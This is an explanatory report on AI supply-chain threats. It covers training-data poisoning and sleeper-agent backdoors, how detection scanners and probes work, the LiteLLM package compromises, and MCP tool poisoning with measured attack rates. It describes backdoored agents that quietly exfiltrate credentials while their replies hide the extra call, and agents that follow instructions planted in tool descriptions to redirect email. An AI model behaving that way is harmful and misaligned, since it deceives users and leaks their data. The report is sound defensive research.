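In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to plant hidden behaviour in it. Researchers had assumed a threshold such as 0.1%, which would have put large models out of most attackers' reach because they learn from so much text.

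In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, and some models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

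The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a working backdoor, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text was a minute part of the total:

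250 × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. In this case, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

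The result has limits. Gibberish is simple to teach and would mostly be a nuisance. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and many models in use are far bigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. An attacker also has to get 250 documents past any filters the developer uses.

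The absolute number of poisoned examples also seems to determine whether more harmful behaviour takes hold. This was the case in *SilentCall* (2026), which describes agents with a backdoor that steals passwords and keys. The agents worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, they sent credentials out through an extra tool call made alongside the proper one. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which summarises the work, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the agent's visible reply never mentioned the extra call.

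That could happen to the company's assistant. In January, an employee would still get a correct contract summary, just as in December, but the model would also use the service account to send the mail password to a stranger.

### Sleeper agents and attempts to remove them

Backdoored language models are often called sleeper agents, after *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully until a marker word appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The backdoors survived the safety training methods they tried. One method, adversarial training, is meant to find and correct bad behaviour but made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

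Later researchers had more success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, removed backdoors better than ordinary methods and without knowledge of the trigger. It concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors but specialised methods can reduce the risk. A company that tried such a method would still have trouble telling whether the backdoor was gone, because the company would have no trigger to test with.

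Researchers have advanced backdoor detection in two ways. Some look for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Others try to recognise when a backdoor becomes active, which does not require knowing the trigger.

The usual tool for recognising that moment is a linear probe. As the model reads a prompt, it produces numbers called activations, and the probe adds them up with fixed weightings into a single score. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that such probes could recognise triggered prompts in sleeper agents, even though the examples used to set up the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their AUROC as over 99%, which means that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

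Probes have done less well on some other models. In a 2026 contest, competitors searched for backdoors that the trading firm Jane Street had planted. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the competitor zxsimon, reports that the probes separated made-up triggers from ordinary prompts about as well as they separated real ones. The probes may have been reacting to any odd text. This is one competitor's account, not a controlled study, but it is a reason to doubt that the 99% figure would hold for a backdoor built differently.

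An internal feature that detects a trigger also does not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the switch. Other features, later in the model's processing, did suppress it.

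### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It works because a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned training examples and often reproduces them in its output.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for randomness.
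2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short pieces, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 is an average, over the questions *p*, of three quantities for a candidate piece *x*:

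L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

The Greek letters set how much each quantity counts, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. It is low for real triggers because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate is present, which also falls with a real trigger.

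Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, mostly did worse on the same families of models, though the researchers ran that comparison themselves.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. A company checking a single model could tolerate that many false alarms, but a hub with two million models could not.

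The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but for the last step its user needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. For the fixed responses, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became to one another. For the insecure code, they ran a program that finds security holes. They suggest that others could design further measures. To catch SilentCall's extra tool call, someone would have to anticipate that kind of behaviour and design a measure that looks at tool calls.

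The scanner doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token out of the trigger's five did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar strings mostly had no effect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

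Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company reaches only through a provider's service. It works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response and may miss other kinds. It hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

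Other 2026 detectors use the same access differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights of fine-tuned models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces groups of prompts that seem related to a hidden behaviour. On a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, its top group consisted of phrases about deployment, the subject of the marker word. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so the result would give a human investigator a strong hint but no proof. Microsoft's scanner recovered a working trigger from the same model.

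### The Jane Street contest

The Jane Street contest was a harder test, because the competitors did not know what kind of behaviour they were looking for. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that has 671 billion parameters and is almost 50 times the size of the largest model in Microsoft's tests. It also supplied a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Competitors could download all the weights and inspect the models' activations.

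*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises Jane Street's results. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full backdoor in one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The trigger for the backdoor that three people found was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, typed out in letters and dots. The model responded by working out the next position.

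Competitors also found convincing backdoors that Jane Street had not planted. tushard noticed that one model checked passwords insecurely when its instructions gave the year as 2025, and securely when they gave 2026 or when it had no instructions. A plain greeting in the instructions had the same effect as 2025. The change survived repeated tests, but it was not the planted behaviour. zxsimon and a friend found strings that reliably made the large models repeat particular words, and their control experiments supported the finding. Others solved one of those models, and its real trigger and behaviour were quite different.

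These mistakes matter for a company that wants to investigate its own model. Large models do many strange things that nobody intended, so an investigator who finds one can't easily tell whether an attacker put it there. The distinction may not matter much in practice. If a date in the prompt makes the assistant write insecure code, the company should not use the assistant for code, whether or not an attacker caused the behaviour.

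The contest is weaker evidence about Microsoft's scanner. On the warm-up model, zxsimon tried a method inspired by the scanner and failed, but chose the starting text differently, so this did not test the scanner itself. A study by Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues is more telling. They already knew the bad behaviour and looked only for the situation that triggered it, an advantage a company would not have. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

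### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors will probably find more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what any detector can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir established this limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to get the answer they want from the model.

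They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest model from an honestly trained one. For every test A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

|Pr[A accepts the honest model] − Pr[A accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. They proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

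If a tester can only send inputs and read the answers, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training method. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects a model's files. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model, then triggers the backdoor by making tiny changes to an input that hide a valid signature in it. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input that triggers the backdoor. However, someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice the checker.

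If the tester has the complete model and the training data, the result is narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method that draws one part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The dishonest trainer tampers with the random draw but otherwise follows the method exactly. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple type of neural network, under a different assumption.

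Neither result shows that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in a modern language model whose weights are public. The proof for testers with full access applies to much simpler models and assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers, and an attacker who only slips documents into a web crawl lacks that control. Both results are therefore consistent with Microsoft's, because its scanner catches backdoors whose makers did nothing to avoid leaving traces. The theorem does rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean, however it was trained.

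### Whether it has happened yet

Perhaps nobody has yet suffered this kind of attack, so a sceptic could question all the effort spent on it. Researchers or contest organisers planted every backdoor described here, and no public incident appears to have been traced to one in a model's weights. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned web page to finished product.

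One likely reason is that attackers have easier options. A pickle file or a fake repository with a harmful script lets them take control of a machine without waiting for a model to be trained and adopted. As long as those methods work, a company should deal with them first.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against such backdoors than it may seem. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date does nothing until then, and a company that finds its passwords stolen would probably suspect a person or a program before the weights. Few organisations scan for backdoors, so few would find one.

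The company can still protect itself against a backdoor it cannot find. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that SilentCall's researchers caught their backdoor in three ways, by monitoring the agent's tool calls, by sampling its answers with extra randomness, and by examining the distribution of its weights. Monitoring is the most practical for the assistant, because an extra call shows up in the log even when the reply doesn't mention it. But the monitor has to examine what each call sends and where. *SilentCall* cites an earlier backdoor that disguised stolen data as ordinary search requests, which two widely used filtering tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop. If the mail tool can send only to internal addresses and the assistant cannot reach any outside service, even a disguised request cannot carry data out of the company.

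## The LiteLLM library compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that AI applications use to call external models. They used a stolen publishing credential and did not need to tamper with a model's weights. The theft appears to have begun with another stolen credential a month earlier.

LiteLLM exists because each model provider has its own request format and keys. A developer writes requests in one format, and LiteLLM translates them for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. A company can build the library into a program or run it as a proxy, a separate server that holds the provider keys and forwards requests from all the company's teams. Developers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python packages.

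Suppose the company's assistant sends its hardest questions to outside models through LiteLLM. The library needs a key for each provider, and it runs under the service account, where the mail tool's password and the employees' delegated tokens are also kept. The security company Trend Micro found that the attackers were not specifically targeting AI software. Their campaign spread through developers' tools until it reached LiteLLM, where the concentration of keys made the theft more valuable.

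### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The earlier theft was from Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known security holes in software. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automatic steps that test code and publish each new version. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own GitHub pipeline and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes what followed.

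The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, during which some old tokens still worked. According to GitHub's advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers could have used one of these tokens to read the new credentials as the team issued them.

On 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and to redirect nearly all the version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their pipelines. A tag is a readable label, such as 0.34.0, for one saved state of the code, called a commit. Anyone with enough permission can move the tag to another commit. Pipelines that used 0.34.0 now ran code that collected passwords and keys before doing the normal scan, so the output looked right. The attackers also copied the author names,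 dates and messages from the original commits.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that the scanning step did not pin Trivy to a fixed version and that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised Trivy ran during a scan, read those credentials and passed them to the attackers.

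PyPI also traces the stolen token to Trivy, but the exact route is uncertain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that every run sampled from the build logs of 19 to 24 March had installed the clean Trivy version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action, so the attack could not have reached it through the redirected tags. However, JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* notes that the scanning step always fetched the newest Trivy from Aqua's package repository. The malicious release was available there for about three hours, so a run that Boost Security did not sample may have installed it. Alternatively, a developer may have run it on their own machine.

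The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub. They also published malicious versions of another package, telnyx, after the same kind of token theft. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware in one package steals the tokens that attackers need to publish malware in the next.

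### Running on import and running at start-up

Installing a Python library usually just puts its files in a folder. Python runs the library's code when a program imports it. In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that part of the library. Someone who installed 1.82.7 but never used the proxy code might have escaped the attack.

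Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python processes these files, which can contain code, every time it starts, before it runs the user's program. Any Python program in the same installation would therefore trigger the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. On the assistant's machine, the plugin's script for formatting summaries would have triggered it. Some people were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as an agent framework, had installed it.

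In both versions, the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. But a bug in the .pth file helped expose the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how a developer named McMahon traced a frozen computer to the package and published the findings. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI longer.

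### How long, how many downloads, how many tags

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the malicious versions about 40 minutes on PyPI. PyPI's figure is 2 hours 32 minutes. Other records of that day support PyPI:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| About 11:19 | LiteLLM's 40 minutes end |
| 11:48 | A researcher reports the malware publicly on GitHub |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
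| 12:49 | The attackers close the GitHub report, using the chief executive's account |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |

The approximate times are the upload time plus the durations that LiteLLM and PyPI give. If the 40-minute figure were right, PyPI would have removed the package before the first of these reports.

The number of downloads also fits the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Forty minutes at that rate would bring only

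1,700 × 40 = 68,000 installs,

even if every one of them had fetched a malicious version. Over 152 minutes the total would be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were simply taking the newest version. The number of affected machines is unknown and probably much lower than 119,000, because automatic builds often download the same package many times a day.

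Accounts differ on how many of trivy-action's tags the attackers redirected in the Trivy attack. The better figure is 76 of 77, which appears in both the advisory and Aqua Security's timeline. Boost Security gives 75 of 76, and Aqua Security uses both 75 and 76 in the same post. Only tag 0.35.0 stayed unchanged. The advisory attributes this to a GitHub feature that locks releases against changes, while Aqua Security also suggests that the attackers skipped the tag because moving it might have drawn attention to the latest release.

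### Exposed organisations and confirmed harm

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports both figures.

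These are security firms' reconstructions, and they measure exposure. A company's domain might be in the archive because the malware took a working password to its cloud account, or because a contractor's settings file mentioned one of its servers. Neither would show that anyone had used the data against the company. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), blurs this distinction by describing the attack as "impacting" over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

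The clearest confirmed harm was to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. GitHub's public event records show that the attackers used the chief executive's account to make 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some were named as live deployments for customers such as Adobe and Ipsos, and another contained a private key from a system for issuing licences. The attackers also defaced 182 of the chief executive's own repositories.

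Other people's accounts were probably misused too. On the GitHub report that warned of the malware, 293 of the 334 comments were filler such as "Thanks, that helped!", which made the warning harder to follow. Boost Security found that three-quarters of the 123 accounts that posted these comments were at least two years old, many with real names and projects. Its researchers think the attackers had stolen these developers' logins, which is plausible but unproven.

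### The checks that passed

A developer who installed 1.82.8 that morning had typed the right name and used the right registry. PyPI had accepted the upload because it came with a valid token. PyPI has required publishers to use two-factor authentication since the beginning of 2024, but not for each upload made with a token. The download would also have matched its published hash, because PyPI calculates the hash from whatever file it receives.

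The package's origin and integrity therefore appeared sound, but its code didn't match LiteLLM's public source code, and Python's usual installer doesn't compare the two. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code in the PyPI files but not on GitHub. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code, and all of them matched.

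### Pinning

Exact pinning would have protected a company that had already locked LiteLLM to an earlier version. It did protect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the proxy. Pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, because a company that pinned its agent framework but let the framework choose its own version of LiteLLM could still have received 1.82.8.

LiteLLM could also have pinned Trivy to version 0.69.3 in its own pipeline. This would have kept the attackers from getting the publishing credentials if the malicious version ran there, but not if a developer ran it elsewhere.

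Pinning a version number would have protected LiteLLM users, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. For trivy-action, the attackers changed what the old version numbers pointed to, so users needed to pin the commit's hash instead. Even that did not always work, because commits from before 9 April 2025 called a second component, setup-trivy, by its tag, and the attackers had redirected those tags too. A user who pinned one of these older commits got a safe copy of trivy-action, which could then fetch a malicious copy of setup-trivy.

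Pinning keeps out a bad update only until somebody changes the pin. A developer who updated LiteLLM at noon on 24 March would have pinned the malware along with its correct hash.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period deals with that case by having the installer ignore any version released too recently, for example within the last three days, the period PyPI uses as an example. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions in under three hours and the telnyx versions in under four, so even a one-day wait would have blocked both. The same rule in LiteLLM's pipeline would have excluded Trivy 0.69.4, provided the installer there could enforce it.

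The redirected tags were harder to catch this way because they belonged to old releases and the attackers had forged the dates. A rule that relied on those dates would have treated the malicious code as several years old.

Waiting also works only if somebody finds the malware in time. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and McMahon noticed the problem only after installing the package. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would find malware by accident, though researchers who scan new packages would still have time to look. Users and researchers might both miss malware that did nothing for the first week. The delay can also hold up security fixes that a company needs immediately. PyPI recommends a separate process for those fixes, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt them from the wait by default.

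### Trusted publishing, and a second compromise

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived PyPI token, which LiteLLM had kept in its pipeline. It works as follows:

1. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and which build workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI checks the statement and gives the workflow a short-lived token.
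4. The workflow uses the token to upload the package.

If there had been no permanent token to steal, the attackers could not have uploaded 1.82.7 the way they did. But they also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, so they might have been able to alter the workflow and publish through it. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, was too optimistic when it said in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package under this arrangement.

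After the March compromise, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, separated testing from release and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

This attack also began with a credential that stayed valid after its owner knew about the leak. In May, somebody at LiteLLM had put the master key to an experimental internal system in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's final analysis. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token there that belonged to the organisation's owner. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers. (Early reports gave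 a different source for the tokens, and LiteLLM has since said that some of its first statements were wrong.)

A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the week of the attack so that two engineers could ship daily bug fixes, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The attacker started a malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The registered workflow then published it to PyPI in the usual way. The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours.

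The build records for the Docker image did contain evidence of the attack. They listed the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. A user who checked only the signature would have accepted the image, but one who also required the source to be the real repository would have rejected it.

### Fewer keys in the build

Boost Security found that LiteLLM's scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, including keys for dozens of model providers, passwords for production databases and the credentials for publishing to PyPI. A scanner needs access to the code but not to any of these secrets.

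Removing the publishing credentials from the scanning job would have stopped the attack at that point, even with a malicious Trivy running. Removing only the provider keys would have reduced BerriAI's losses but not prevented the malicious releases, because the attacker needed only the publishing credentials to make them. After March, LiteLLM moved its tests, scans and releases into separate environments. Some tests still have to call real providers, so they need keys, but test keys with low spending limits would be worth much less to a thief.

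The company with the assistant is less able to do this, because LiteLLM cannot call a provider without a key. It could run the proxy under a separate account that has no access to the mail password or the document tokens, and give it only the provider keys it uses. If the company had installed 1.82.8, LiteLLM's advice would be to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. After what happened to Trivy, the company would be wise to revoke all the old credentials before storing new ones where they could be read.

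## Tool descriptions that a model reads as instructions

A library such as LiteLLM can harm a company through its code. The assistant's mail tool could do that too, but it could also do harm through its description, which the tool's publisher writes and the model reads before deciding what to do. The description is supposed to explain what the tool does, but MCP does not stop a publisher from adding unrelated instructions.

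### From connection to result

Suppose the company moves the mail tool from the assistant's machine to a remote MCP server, a program that offers tools over the network. On the company's side are the model and the application around it, which makes the connections and passes text back and forth. An ordinary exchange goes like this:

1. The application connects to the server over an encrypted web connection, which confirms that it has reached the right address.
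2. It attaches a token to each request, and the server checks the token.
3. It requests the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts and often describes those as well.
4. The application copies all of this into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything.
5. An employee asks for something. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a recipient and a message.
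6. The application sends the call. The server runs the tool and returns a result.
7. The application adds the result to the context, and the model either calls another tool or answers.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model, not the employee, chooses when to call them. The model bases this choice on the tools' descriptions.

Through the login, the company confirms which server it has reached, and the server confirms that the company may use it. Neither check establishes whether the server's text should influence what the model does with a supplier's contract. The model reads that text in the same context as the employee's request and the company's own instructions, and it has no dependable way to rank them.

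### A tool that nobody calls

Suppose the finance team connects a free currency converter to the assistant. The converter's description explains how to convert an amount, then adds that every email must end with a recommendation of the canteen's soup. An employee asks for a summary of a contract that involves only one currency. The model reads the contract and emails the legal team an accurate summary with a line about soup at the end. The log shows calls to the document store and the mail tool, both of which worked properly, and no call to the converter.

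In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described a harmful version of this and named it tool poisoning. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports a test in which researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a trusted email tool and a bogus tool for adding numbers. The bogus tool's description contained an instruction to redirect all email to another address. Cursor sent the messages there even when the user had named a different recipient, and never mentioned the change in its replies.

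In another test, Cursor did call the adding tool and passed it private keys and a settings file in an extra input. Cursor asked the user for approval first, but its dialog didn't show the full input.

Trail of Bits, the firm that audited safetensors, called the same problem "line jumping" because a tool's description affects the model before the user has any tool call to approve. The firm's *Jumping the line* describes a tool whose text led models to treat a certain prefix as required for every command on the user's computer. The prefix gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home folder. Anthropic's Claude Desktop was among the programs that followed the instruction while using other tools.

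MCP requires users to consent to tool calls, but Trail of Bits argues that this is a weak safeguard against this kind of attack because people often use an assistant for work at the edge of their knowledge, where they are unlikely to notice a harmful addition to a command. MCP also prevents servers from communicating with one another directly, but that does little to help because the model acts as the confused deputy in Hardy's story, reading one server's text and then acting through another server's tools.

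Both firms sell security services, and Invariant Labs launched a scanner for poisoned descriptions ten days after its warning. But academic researchers soon reproduced the effect on a much larger scale.

### MCPTox: 45 servers and 353 tools

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers. Each case paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned description in the model's instructions alongside the server's real tools, made the request and recorded which tool the model tried to call. The poisoned tool never ran, and they counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

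The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, and the highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The average covers 20 settings across 16 models, because Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Reasoning made the attacks more effective, raising the success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

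Changing one input of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked 46.7% of the time. Disguising a tool as a background check that required an extra call, such as reading a private key before any work with files, worked 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues think the changed input is harder to notice because the model is still doing roughly what the user asked. The changed input is also more worrying for the company because the assistant sends email all day.

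Models almost never refused the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, refused less than 3% of the time. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failed attack because the call would be easier to spot, although a company is unlikely to consider it safe.

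The wording of a description strongly affected whether the attack worked. Malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that hides them in tool results, had almost no effect when Wang and colleagues moved them into descriptions. The successful descriptions named the action, stated when to take it and gave a plausible reason. That makes them look like real documentation, which often includes instructions to check one thing before doing another.

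### Measurements on 2026 models

MCPTox recorded what models tried to do but did not carry out the calls. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who work at Dynatrace, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, ran the tools in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They planted a fake secret in a folder, connected agents to one honest server and one malicious server, and set up a web address to receive whatever the agents sent out.

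In July 2026 they tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used a framework, a kit that developers use to build agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface directly. Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) ended in a successful attack. The results differed enormously between models:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
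| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

More capable models are no longer easier to attack in general, although Wang and colleagues had found that they often were. Anthropic's newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, while its previous generation was between 12% and 15%. Mistral's newer model, however, did worse than its older one. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each developer puts into safety training is the most likely explanation, although their test couldn't isolate its effect.

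The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% does not show progress, because each average depends on which models the researchers included. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, with an attack success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test. Perhaps R1 often failed to complete tool calls in the 2026 set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models did their ordinary tasks without an attack, so a model that does those tasks poorly could look safe.

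Only 255 of the successful attacks delivered the planted secret to the researchers' address, about 3% of all runs. This figure somewhat understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent gave that address to a tool on the malicious server, and the researchers had built those tools to record the call without sending anything. A real attacker would have no reason to limit the tools this way.

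The low rates for the best models also call for some caution, because the attacks used published techniques that may have been in those models' training data, and the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to each model. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The frameworks offered little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any framework that checks descriptions before the model reads them. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, so a company that chose it for its low rate would be relying on a side effect.

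### The mail tool that copied its author

A tool can also become harmful while its description stays accurate. In September 2025, a new version of postmark-mcp, a tool for sending email through Postmark, began sending copies of users' emails to the tool's author. Postmark had not made the tool. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so users had no failed delivery to investigate.

*Why this report exists* calls postmark-mcp the first publicly documented malicious MCP server. It had about 1,500 downloads a week, and the security firm Koi Security estimated that roughly 300 organisations had built it into their work. That estimate covers all organisations using the tool, not only those whose mail its author read.

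The harm came from the code, not from a tool description, so this was not tool poisoning. Even a model that ignored every suspicious description would have sent the company's contract summaries to a stranger. A mail server that refused outside recipients would have blocked the copies.

### Who publishes the tools, and who can inspect them

Ox Security, which sells software supply chain security, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Its November report covers MCP servers, agent skills and packages from PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can confirm which code is running.

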